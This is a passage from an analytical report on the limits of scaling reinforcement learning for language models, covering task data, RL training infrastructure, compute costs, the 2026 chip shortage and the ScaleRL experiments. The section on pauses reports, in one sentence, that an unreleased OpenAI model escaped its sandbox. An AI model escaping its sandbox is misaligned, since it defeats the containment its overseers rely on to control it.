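A company whose product people already use for work can collect tasks from them. A user's request supplies a realistic prompt, and what the user does with the result gives some indication of its quality. According to SemiAnalysis, user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of coding software, to train competitive models without a leading laboratory's resources. Cursor's Composer models are the best public evidence for this approach, but Cursor also used a lot of RL compute and, for Composer 2.5, an open base model from Moonshot AI. How much the user data contributed is unknown.

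Google may have the most to gain, since it owns widely used programs for email, documents and spreadsheets and can see how hundreds of millions of people work in them. SemiAnalysis thinks Google's internal politics are a bigger obstacle than the technology. Other developers have to copy such programs or reach agreements with their owners. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe.

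Some product owners are restricting access instead. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, and Google has made products such as Gmail harder to scrape, which makes them harder to copy. The supply of realistic tasks set inside such products therefore depends partly on whether their owners cooperate.

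## The view that training systems are the limit

A developer with good tasks and enough chips still has to make the training run work. In June 2025 Patel and AJ called infrastructure a big, separate bottleneck and wrote that RL takes a much larger engineering team to set up than pretraining. In pretraining, the text exists before the run starts and all the chips do the same kind of work on it, whereas an RL run generates its training data as it goes. The RL run therefore connects several systems that work at different speeds, and a fault in one can slow or ruin the whole run.

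### One step through the machines

In the system that Microsoft AI built for MAI-Thinking-1, a training step runs as follows:

1. A controller picks a task and requests a group of rollouts.
2. One set of chips, the generators, writes the rollouts. When the model calls a tool, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment, usually on ordinary processors) runs the command and returns the output.
3. A grader scores each rollout, and the software turns the scores into advantages.
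4. A second set of chips, the learner, updates the model's parameters.
5. The learner sends the new parameters back to the generators.

Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, 4,096 for generation and 768 for the learner. Generation used 84% of the chips, although it needs only 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter that RL uses on each token. If the run trained once on every token it generated, each learner chip did sixteen times as much arithmetic as each generation chip.

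Sending the parameters back to the generators is also a large task. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, and the learner and the generators divide them among chips differently. At the start of a job, Microsoft AI's software works out which slice each learner chip has to send to which generator, then sends only those slices in each transfer. During a transfer, generators sit idle and unfinished rollouts fall further behind the current model.

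### Why generation is slow

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters from memory. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit parameter is 2 bytes and needs 2 operations per token, or one operation per byte, so an H100 writing a single rollout would use about a three-hundredth of its arithmetic capacity.

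Generating many rollouts at once is more efficient because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each rollout needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results for the tokens so far. When rollouts are long, their caches can fill the memory before there are enough rollouts to keep the chip busy. Microsoft AI found that cache memory was the main constraint for answers of up to 128,000 tokens. It spread the load across more chips, and it had also designed the model so that five of every six attention layers look back only 512 tokens, which lets the software delete older cache entries for those layers.

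In agent tasks, each turn adds a little text to a long history, so most of the work is reading. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open training system, explains that if a turn is sent to a chip without the right cache, the chip has to process the whole history again. Miles therefore keeps all turns of a rollout on the same server. In a test run, the earlier text was in the cache 96% of the time. Microsoft AI reached 97% to 98%.

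### Waiting for the longest rollouts

In the simplest design, called synchronous training, the learner waits for the whole batch:

time per step ≈ time per token × length of the longest rollout + time for the update

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, puts generation at 50% to 80% of a training step's duration. In its data, the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times as long as the median. At 50 tokens per second, an 8,000-token rollout takes less than 3 minutes and a 128,000-token rollout takes 43, so most chips would spend most of the step idle, waiting for the longest rollouts. Adding chips would not shorten the wait, because the model has to generate each rollout's tokens in order. Discarding the slowest rollouts would shorten it, but would also remove many attempts at the hardest problems.

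Asynchronous training removes the wait. The generators keep working and put finished groups in a buffer, and the learner takes whatever is ready. DORA also keeps several versions of the model running, so a long rollout can finish on the version that started it while new rollouts use the latest one.

On 128 chips, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. Most of that gain came from asynchrony in general, since DORA was only 11% faster than another asynchronous method, which pauses long rollouts and resumes them on the updated model. In production on 4,096 chips, DORA sped up generation 3.6-fold for mathematics and tool-based reasoning and up to 6.2-fold for agent tasks. The whole run speeds up by less because generation is only part of each step. If generation takes 50% to 80% of a synchronous step, even instantaneous generation would make the step only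 two to five times as fast.

Asynchrony also keeps chips from sitting idle. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports that chips were busy 93% of the time in its asynchronous system and 45% in veRL, a widely used alternative. A chip counted as busy may still be waiting for data from memory, so these figures are much higher than the share of peak arithmetic speed that either system achieved.

### Learning from an outdated model

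By the time a long rollout reaches the learner, the model may have changed many times. The update rule corrects for this by comparing each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the generator wrote it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split that ratio into two factors:

new model in learner ÷ old model in generator = (old model in learner ÷ old model in generator) × (new model in learner ÷ old model in learner)

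The first factor is the numerical difference between the two programs, and the second is staleness, which is how much the model has changed since it generated the rollout. GRPO and similar methods apply the correction to each token, although the score is for the whole rollout. Zheng and colleagues show that this is a good approximation only when both factors stay close to 1.

Trainers therefore limit how old a rollout can be. Microsoft AI sent new parameters to the generators after every 5 updates and discarded rollouts more than 8 versions, or 40 updates, behind. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues got their best results by letting the learner run up to 8 steps ahead of the generators (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025). In a 100-step test, Hu and colleagues allowed three versions of the model at once and got scores close to those from synchronous training.

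*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that a limit based on age alone may also reject too many of the long rollouts that hard problems tend to need, because these are more out of date when they finish. It proposes giving full weight to the time a finished rollout waits in the buffer, but less to the time spent generating it if the model has changed little. Microsoft AI kept its limit and reduced the learning rate by 10% for long rollouts, so that the model changed less while they were in progress.

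### When two programs disagree

Even with no delay, the generator and the learner give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they run different software, which adds numbers in different orders and rounds differently. If the learner's probability were 0.01% higher for every token, their probabilities for the whole rollout would differ by a factor of 2.7 at 10,000 tokens and about 360,000 at 128,000 tokens. Real errors partly cancel because they go in both directions, but Microsoft AI found that small discrepancies could build up during training until a run collapsed.

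The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer of MAI-Thinking-1, a router sends each token to 8 of 512 groups of parameters, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, so the token passes through different parameters.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routers choose different experts for the same text in two different programs. They had a 30-billion-parameter model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. One of their GRPO runs collapsed at step 120.

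Their remedy is to record which experts the generator chose and make the learner use the same ones. This cut the measured disagreement by half, to nearly the level of a model without experts, and slowed training by only 3.45%. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of chip-hours on a model of the same size. They found that runs with several updates per batch stayed stable only with both this method and a cap on large changes.

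Number formats also affect the mismatch between training and inference. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, with the older FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range of values but has 10 bits for the fraction instead of 7, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are eight times smaller. The change substantially reduced the mismatch and improved results across several RL methods. Microsoft AI kept BF16 in both programs, which worked better than the lower-precision formats it tried. It also replayed the generator's choice of experts.

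### How Microsoft AI kept long runs going

MAI-Thinking-1 is an example of these problems in a large run. Its scores on mathematics, programming and software engineering rose over thousands of steps in what Microsoft AI calls log-linear climbs, in which each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. The training system did not stop the model from improving, but further gains required increasing amounts of training.

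As the model improved in mathematics and science, its training collapsed more than once, causing sudden drops in performance. Restoring a checkpoint saved before a drop often failed because the damage had entered the parameters many steps earlier. Microsoft AI instead collected about a million successful rollouts, mostly from later in the run, and used them to fine-tune a checkpoint from before RL. It then resumed RL from the fine-tuned model, which had most of the skill without the numerical damage.

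Rollouts from very early in the run set the model back, and rollouts from the final version alone gave weaker results once RL resumed, possibly because they were too similar. Microsoft AI also used the same method to carry its progress over to newer base models. Restarts after collapses became less frequent as the company fixed the numerical problems.

Runs can also fail when the model's choices become too predictable or too random. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At low entropy, attempts at the same problem look alike, so the model learns little from comparing them. Microsoft AI controlled entropy by adjusting the limit on how much more probable a token can become. A higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to become common. The ratio of new to old probability could initially range from 0.4 to 2.5. After each step, the software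 raised the upper limit by 0.25, to a maximum of 5, if entropy was below a target of 0.3, and lowered it if entropy was above the target.

Microsoft AI also added a reward for staying in English, because the model began to mix foreign words into its reasoning as rollouts grew longer. This mixing coincided with spikes in the disagreement between generator and learner. The generators sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 97% of the probability. When the learner did not exclude the same tokens, training could diverge within a few steps.

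Two further measures saved compute. One was to test each problem with 16 attempts before generating the full group of 128. A problem with a 1% pass rate has an 85% chance of failing all 16, so it uses about 33 rollouts on average instead of 128. By chance, the test also drops 19% of problems with a true pass rate of 10%.

The other was to raise the limit on rollout length gradually, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in four doublings, because the model rarely needed such long rollouts while it was still weak. Microsoft AI also penalised long answers, more heavily on easy problems than on hard ones, and removed the penalty in the last stage.

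### Ordinary processors for tools and tests

An agent's sandbox has to keep its files and running programs from one command to the next, so it takes up memory even when idle. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. In the runs they sampled, sandboxes were idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetimes while the model produced its next command. Demand was also uneven. In one group of runs, requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together.

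DeepSeek uses the idle time by running many sandboxes on each processor. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit of about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores that runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once, or about 13 per core. One training job can request 32,000 sandboxes. Amazon instead reserves each sandbox's full allocation, which is simpler but requires more servers.

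Sandboxes are a noticeable expense, though they can run on small machines. *VenusRL* (2026) attributes more than 60% of the non-GPU cost of its production agent training to sandboxes. They used only about 8% of a server's memory on average, so much of that money went to unused capacity.

Errors in sandboxes can be a bigger problem than what the sandboxes cost, because errors change the scores. Yan and colleagues ran the accepted solutions to 500 software tasks under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them, mostly when the sandbox had no internet access. An earlier version of Amazon's software could also report a failed command as successful. An RL run would treat such errors as real feedback, so Amazon now checks before training that each task's known solution passes and an empty one fails.

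### What low utilisation costs

Waiting for memory, long rollouts and new parameters lowers utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload uses. The cost of compute is inversely proportional to it:

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

With the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumes, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a price of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost:

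| Part of the assumed range | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utilisation | $160 million (35%) | $280 million (20%) |
| Midpoint | $225 million (25%) | $450 million (12.5%) |
| Lowest utilisation | $375 million (15%) | $1.1 billion (5%) |

A FLOP of RL could therefore cost from a quarter less than a FLOP of pretraining to seven times as much. These ranges are assumptions, and Epoch AI does not apply them consistently. The appendix to the same article uses 1% to 10% for RL, which at the midpoints would make RL about four and a half times as expensive per FLOP as pretraining, instead of twice.

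Microsoft AI's figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's main range. Its pretraining run reached about 20% utilisation. If the learner chips in its largest RL job did equally well and trained once on every generated token, the generators would have run at 1.25% and the whole job at about 4%. If the run discarded half its rollouts, the whole job's utilisation would be about 5%. Both totals are inferred and leave out the arithmetic for attention and for reading agents' histories. They suggest that RL cost Microsoft AI four to five times as much per FLOP as pretraining, so Epoch AI's range may be optimistic for very large runs.

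Some developers can offset part of this. Training data can be generated on chips in different places, and companies keep spare chips for hours of peak customer demand. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory uses these spare chips to generate training data when customers don't need them, at almost no extra cost.

### A cap or a higher price

Tests of possible fixes suggest that most of these obstacles make RL more expensive without limiting how far it can scale. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous designs and found that the one with less idle time reached about the same final performance with less compute. Their largest run stayed stable for 7,400 steps and 100,000 chip-hours. That is fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek disclosed for R1, so it does not show that a run hundreds of times larger would be stable. Microsoft AI's much larger job for MAI-Thinking-1, the company's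 first reasoning model, is better evidence that RL can work across thousands of chips.

A numerical fault can still look like a limit on what RL can do. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer at 32-bit precision, the pass rate that their fitted curve approached rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that had not found the fault might have concluded that more RL was pointless. The fix mattered much less for the same model after other improvements to the method, so this kind of limit comes from the particular system rather than from RL in general.

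Finding such faults takes time. Some of the methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable only after about 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, so a short test would have missed the problem. Developers that have already made these mistakes therefore have an advantage, though it may be shrinking as working systems become public. *Miles v0.1* describes RL on a 744-billion-parameter model with only 64 chips. The median step took 263 seconds, but that figure covers only the first 30 measured steps.

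Long tasks could become a more lasting obstacle. If each rollout takes eight hours and the trainer discards any that are more than 40 updates old, it can make no more than 40 updates in eight hours. A run of 5,000 updates would then take at least 1,000 hours, or six weeks, however many chips the developer had. With week-long rollouts it would take more than two years. Larger batches could make each update more useful, and a looser age limit would allow more updates, at some risk to stability. Patel and AJ expect the same problem in biology and chip manufacturing, where experiments take time that developers can't shorten. Developers could avoid much of the delay by training on shorter tasks, if the skills carry over to longer ones.

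## The view that budgets and chips set the pace

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2025, Josh You argued that RL compute grew very quickly because it started from almost nothing, and that once it had caught up with the rest of training, it could grow only as fast as developers' total compute. This is a simpler explanation of RL's pace because it doesn't depend on poor returns, scarce tasks or difficult engineering, which are problems particular to RL.

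### Closing the gap

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and appeared to have used ten times as much RL compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If a tenfold increase counts as one step, RL was gaining 0.25 steps a month and the largest runs 0.05, so

months to catch up = log₁₀(gap) ÷ (0.25 − 0.05)

A thousandfold gap is three steps and would close in 15 months. You allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months, which gives this range:

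| Initial gap | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 1,000-fold | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

R1 falls between these rows. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage used about 170 times less compute than a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a gap that would close in 11 months. DeepSeek's later disclosure implies a gap of about 500 times, which would take two or three months longer to close. So even a large error in the estimated starting point changes the date only a little.

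Once RL has caught up, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months instead of four. Taking compute from pretraining helps only briefly, because if RL already accounts for half of a model's training compute, giving it the other half would only double RL compute.

Josh You took the growth rate for RL from a single pair of models, and also warned that RL could stall earlier for lack of suitable problems. The argument therefore sets an upper limit on RL's growth, but other constraints could set a lower one.

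### The forecast against the record

RL compute caught up with pretraining compute sooner than You expected, at least at xAI. Two months after the forecast, the company presented a chart showing equal compute for Grok 4's RL and pretraining. Epoch AI puts the model's total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knew of. An equal split would put RL at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 400 times Epoch's high estimate for R1's RL six months earlier. DeepSeek was still well short of parity in December 2025, and Cursor did not pass parity until early 2026.

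The predicted slowdown is harder to check, because no leading developer has published RL totals for successive models since then. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models is a fifth of Grok 4's total a year earlier, which is consistent with a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold annual growth for the largest language-model runs, but that is an average since 2020, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The growth rate that RL was predicted to slow to may itself have fallen.

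Josh You also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL caught up. Progress has not slowed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. RL compute may have kept growing faster than the public figures suggest, but it seems more likely that better data and methods made up the difference. He had allowed that these might also explain most of the early gains.

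### Experiments, final runs and customers

A developer's total compute is far larger than the compute that goes into any model it releases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures the total as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million by then, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so either may have had the most.

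Final training runs get a small part of this. Epoch AI compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the models they released:

| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
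| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public. Epoch AI estimated the cost of their final runs from each model's FLOP, using a range of chip prices and utilisation rates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo family the share falls to about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

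The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research took the other half. In 2024, research had received more than half. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If final training runs again received a tenth of the research share, they cost about $800 million, or 5% of the total. Spending half of that on RL would buy roughly 10²⁶ FLOP at the midpoint of Epoch AI's utilisation range, spread over every model OpenAI released that year.

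On these figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting everything else by about 5%. Another tenfold increase would have been much harder. If every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2025 had worked on a single RL run for 90 days at 12.5% utilisation, the run would have used

1.74 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.125 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

An RL run with ten times Grok 4's inferred RL compute would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have occupied all of OpenAI's chips for more than four months, leaving none for experiments or customers. This is the best evidence for the budget view, because the constraint applies no matter how good the tasks and training methods are.

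### The shortage of 2026

Demand from customers grew much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate was about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session.

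Epoch AI put possible demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. Supply was therefore ample for short requests but perhaps not for long agent sessions. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity was nearly tripling each year. These figures are rough, partly because the sizes of the models people use are unknown.

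By November the outlook for agents was somewhat better. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. A likely reason is that memory bandwidth has improved faster than arithmetic speed. The added bandwidth should also help RL systems generate rollouts faster. But 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated in May.

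Developers responded by rationing. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting access at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free computing power for more lucrative uses, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. In April GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding agent. Heavy users were reaching their limits after a few prompts, according to Kim (2026) in *the great compute crunch*. In September OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

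Rationing raises the real cost of RL, because a developer that is turning customers away loses the revenue its training chips would have earned, on top of paying their rent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. If half of that spending went to serving customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar spent on serving brought in about $3.40. An RL run that cost $450 million in chip time would then displace about $1.5 billion in sales. The loss may be smaller, since the customers turned away may bring in less than the average, and training at off-peak hours avoids some of it.

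Suppliers could not catch up quickly. The Economist reports that the five largest cloud companies raised their planned capital spending by 190% between 2024 and 2026, to $677 billion, while about 50 makers of chips and other hardware raised theirs by only 45%. The three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, had sold most of their 2026 supply by April, and The Economist expected demand to exceed supply for at least three more years. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost about 30% more than it had the previous November.

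The shortage was also spreading to ordinary processors. Morgan Stanley estimated that agent systems need one ordinary processor for every AI chip, while chatbot systems need one for every twelve.

### Money arrives faster than chips

Anthropic's accounts show that a developer can have plenty of money and still be short of compute. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent more than that in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

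About half of the third-quarter spending, $5 billion, went to short-term contracts that cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to the stock-market filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These contracts were a main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic still had ample funds, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

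Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from these chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Construction is slower, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

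The leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

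You's argument would then apply a second time, to the developers' total compute. Growth would have to slow to the industry's pace, unless spending on chips and data centres, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. Each slower rate lengthens the wait for the next tenfold increase:

| What is growing | Growth | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute, from o1 to o3 | tenfold in 4 months | 4 months |
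| Compute for the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times a year | 17 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times a year | 20 months |
| The world's AI compute, 2025 | 3 times a year | 25 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year | 69 months |

The last row shows the pace for a developer whose budget stays flat. If tenfold increases in RL compute continue to matter as much as they did between o1 and o3, gains that once took months will take the industry years.

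### Pauses and proposed limits

In the second half of 2026, developers also began to hold back training deliberately. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). It is unclear whether this was the same pause, or how much RL it stopped.

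In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a more specific delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. At fourfold annual growth, compute increases by about 17% in six weeks, so the delay is small next to the increases You described. It also does not cover RL on models that Anthropic has already pretrained, and chips reserved for the postponed run could go to RL, experiments or customers in the meantime.

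OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. At OpenAI, the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76.

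Kaplan replied in December that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would scale up RL instead, which he thought might be more dangerous. His figures show how much capability such a limit could miss. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The matching losses fit SemiAnalysis' report that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If that report is right, the whole difference in capability came from later training.

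No such agreement is in force, so these proposals cannot explain RL's growth so far. But a binding limit on perplexity would probably increase RL's share of compute, even if the number of chips and the returns on RL stayed the same.

### Why budgets do not settle RL's share

Budgets explain how much compute a developer has, but not how the developer divides it between pretraining and RL. In the same year, DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, while xAI used equal amounts for both. A tight budget cannot account for this difference, because either company could have moved compute from one stage to the other.

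Anthropic's figures raise the same difficulty. Even if a model had used 10²⁶ FLOP entirely for RL, that compute would have cost about $450 million at Epoch AI's midpoint utilisation, under 5% of Anthropic's compute spending in a single quarter. The company could have afforded much larger runs, but evidently expected more from using the compute for experiments, customers or other models. Low returns on further RL or a shortage of good tasks could explain that choice.

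Growth in total compute probably still mattered more than changes in RL's share. SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute going to post-training and RL rose elevenfold between early 2024 and late 2026. If their total compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, it rose about 45-fold, and the compute going to post-training and RL rose about 500-fold. The share is now about 55% and cannot double again, so nearly all further growth would have to come from more total compute.

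The total also depends partly on what RL achieves. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Demand for coding agents, which developers train with RL, drove much of the industry's growth. If RL had stopped improving these agents, developers would have had less revenue to spend on chips and a weaker case for borrowing. So a budget that looks like an independent limit may reflect the returns on earlier RL.

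The clearest sign of a limit specific to RL would be a developer leaving chips idle rather than using them for more RL. The 2026 chip shortage makes that hard to observe, because customers would have taken any chips not needed for RL.

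## What controlled experiments show about returns

Company spending is a poor guide to RL's returns, because a developer changes its model, tasks and methods all at once. Since late 2025, several researchers have avoided this problem by holding most of these fixed and varying only the compute or how a run uses it. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the experiments are better evidence about how returns change with compute than about how large they are at the frontier.

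### The ScaleRL curve

The largest of these studies is the one in which Khatri and colleagues developed a training method called ScaleRL. It took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They found that the pass rate followed this curve:

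score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the RL compute used so far, in chip-hours.
- R0 is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, Cmid/C equals 1 and the score is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. The score rises to 0.56 after 10,000 hours and 0.60 after 100,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points, the second adds 3, and a third would add less than half a point.

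The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and then continuing the run. For their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These tests extend the curve two- to threefold, well short of tenfold.

The fitted values for the longest run are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909 hours. On this fit, the model had made about 98% of its eventual gain by 100,000 hours, and ten times more compute would add less than 1.5 points. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns within a single run, but only for one model and one set of problems. A pass through the problems took about 1,500 hours in most runs, so a run of 16,000 hours repeated them roughly ten times. The study did not test whether continually adding new mathematics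 problems would raise the ceiling. Adding coding problems changed the mathematics ceiling little: it was 0.595 with them and 0.610 without.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

Some changes to the ScaleRL method moved the ceiling, and others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint Cmid (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch of 768, rollouts up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
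| Rollouts up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| 8 rollouts per problem instead of 16, same batch | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 32 rollouts per problem, same batch | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

Three repeated runs gave performance ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so differences smaller than that may be noise. Longer rollouts, bigger batches and a bigger model each raised the ceiling by more than that. The bigger model, Scout, also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

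Longer rollouts and bigger batches slow a run's progress at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 hours, while the run with the bigger batch has made only 21%. A developer that compared the two in a short test would pick the standard run, which has the lower ceiling.

Before settling on ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues changed a simpler, GRPO-like method one feature at a time. More precise arithmetic in the last layer and a different loss function, the formula that turns scores into updates, raised its performance ceiling the most. The new loss function, CISPO, limits the weight of a token whose probability has changed too much but still lets the model learn from it, whereas the one from *DAPO* ignores the token. Leaving out problems on which every attempt got the same score and retiring problems once the model solved them in at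 least 90% of attempts also raised the ceiling. The method of normalising the advantages made little difference.

Most of these effects on the ceiling disappeared in the finished method. When the researchers undid one choice at a time in 16,000-hour runs, every version had a ceiling within the 0.02 margin. Going back to DAPO's loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which slowed the run but left its ceiling about the same. Some choices that seem to raise the ceiling may therefore only fix a weakness that another choice could also fix.

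### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

ScaleRL's curve starts from a finished base model, so it can't show whether extra compute would have helped more in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies that question in chess, where runs are small enough to vary both stages. The models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They train on records of human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with RL on puzzles. A rollout scores 1 if every move is correct and 0 otherwise.

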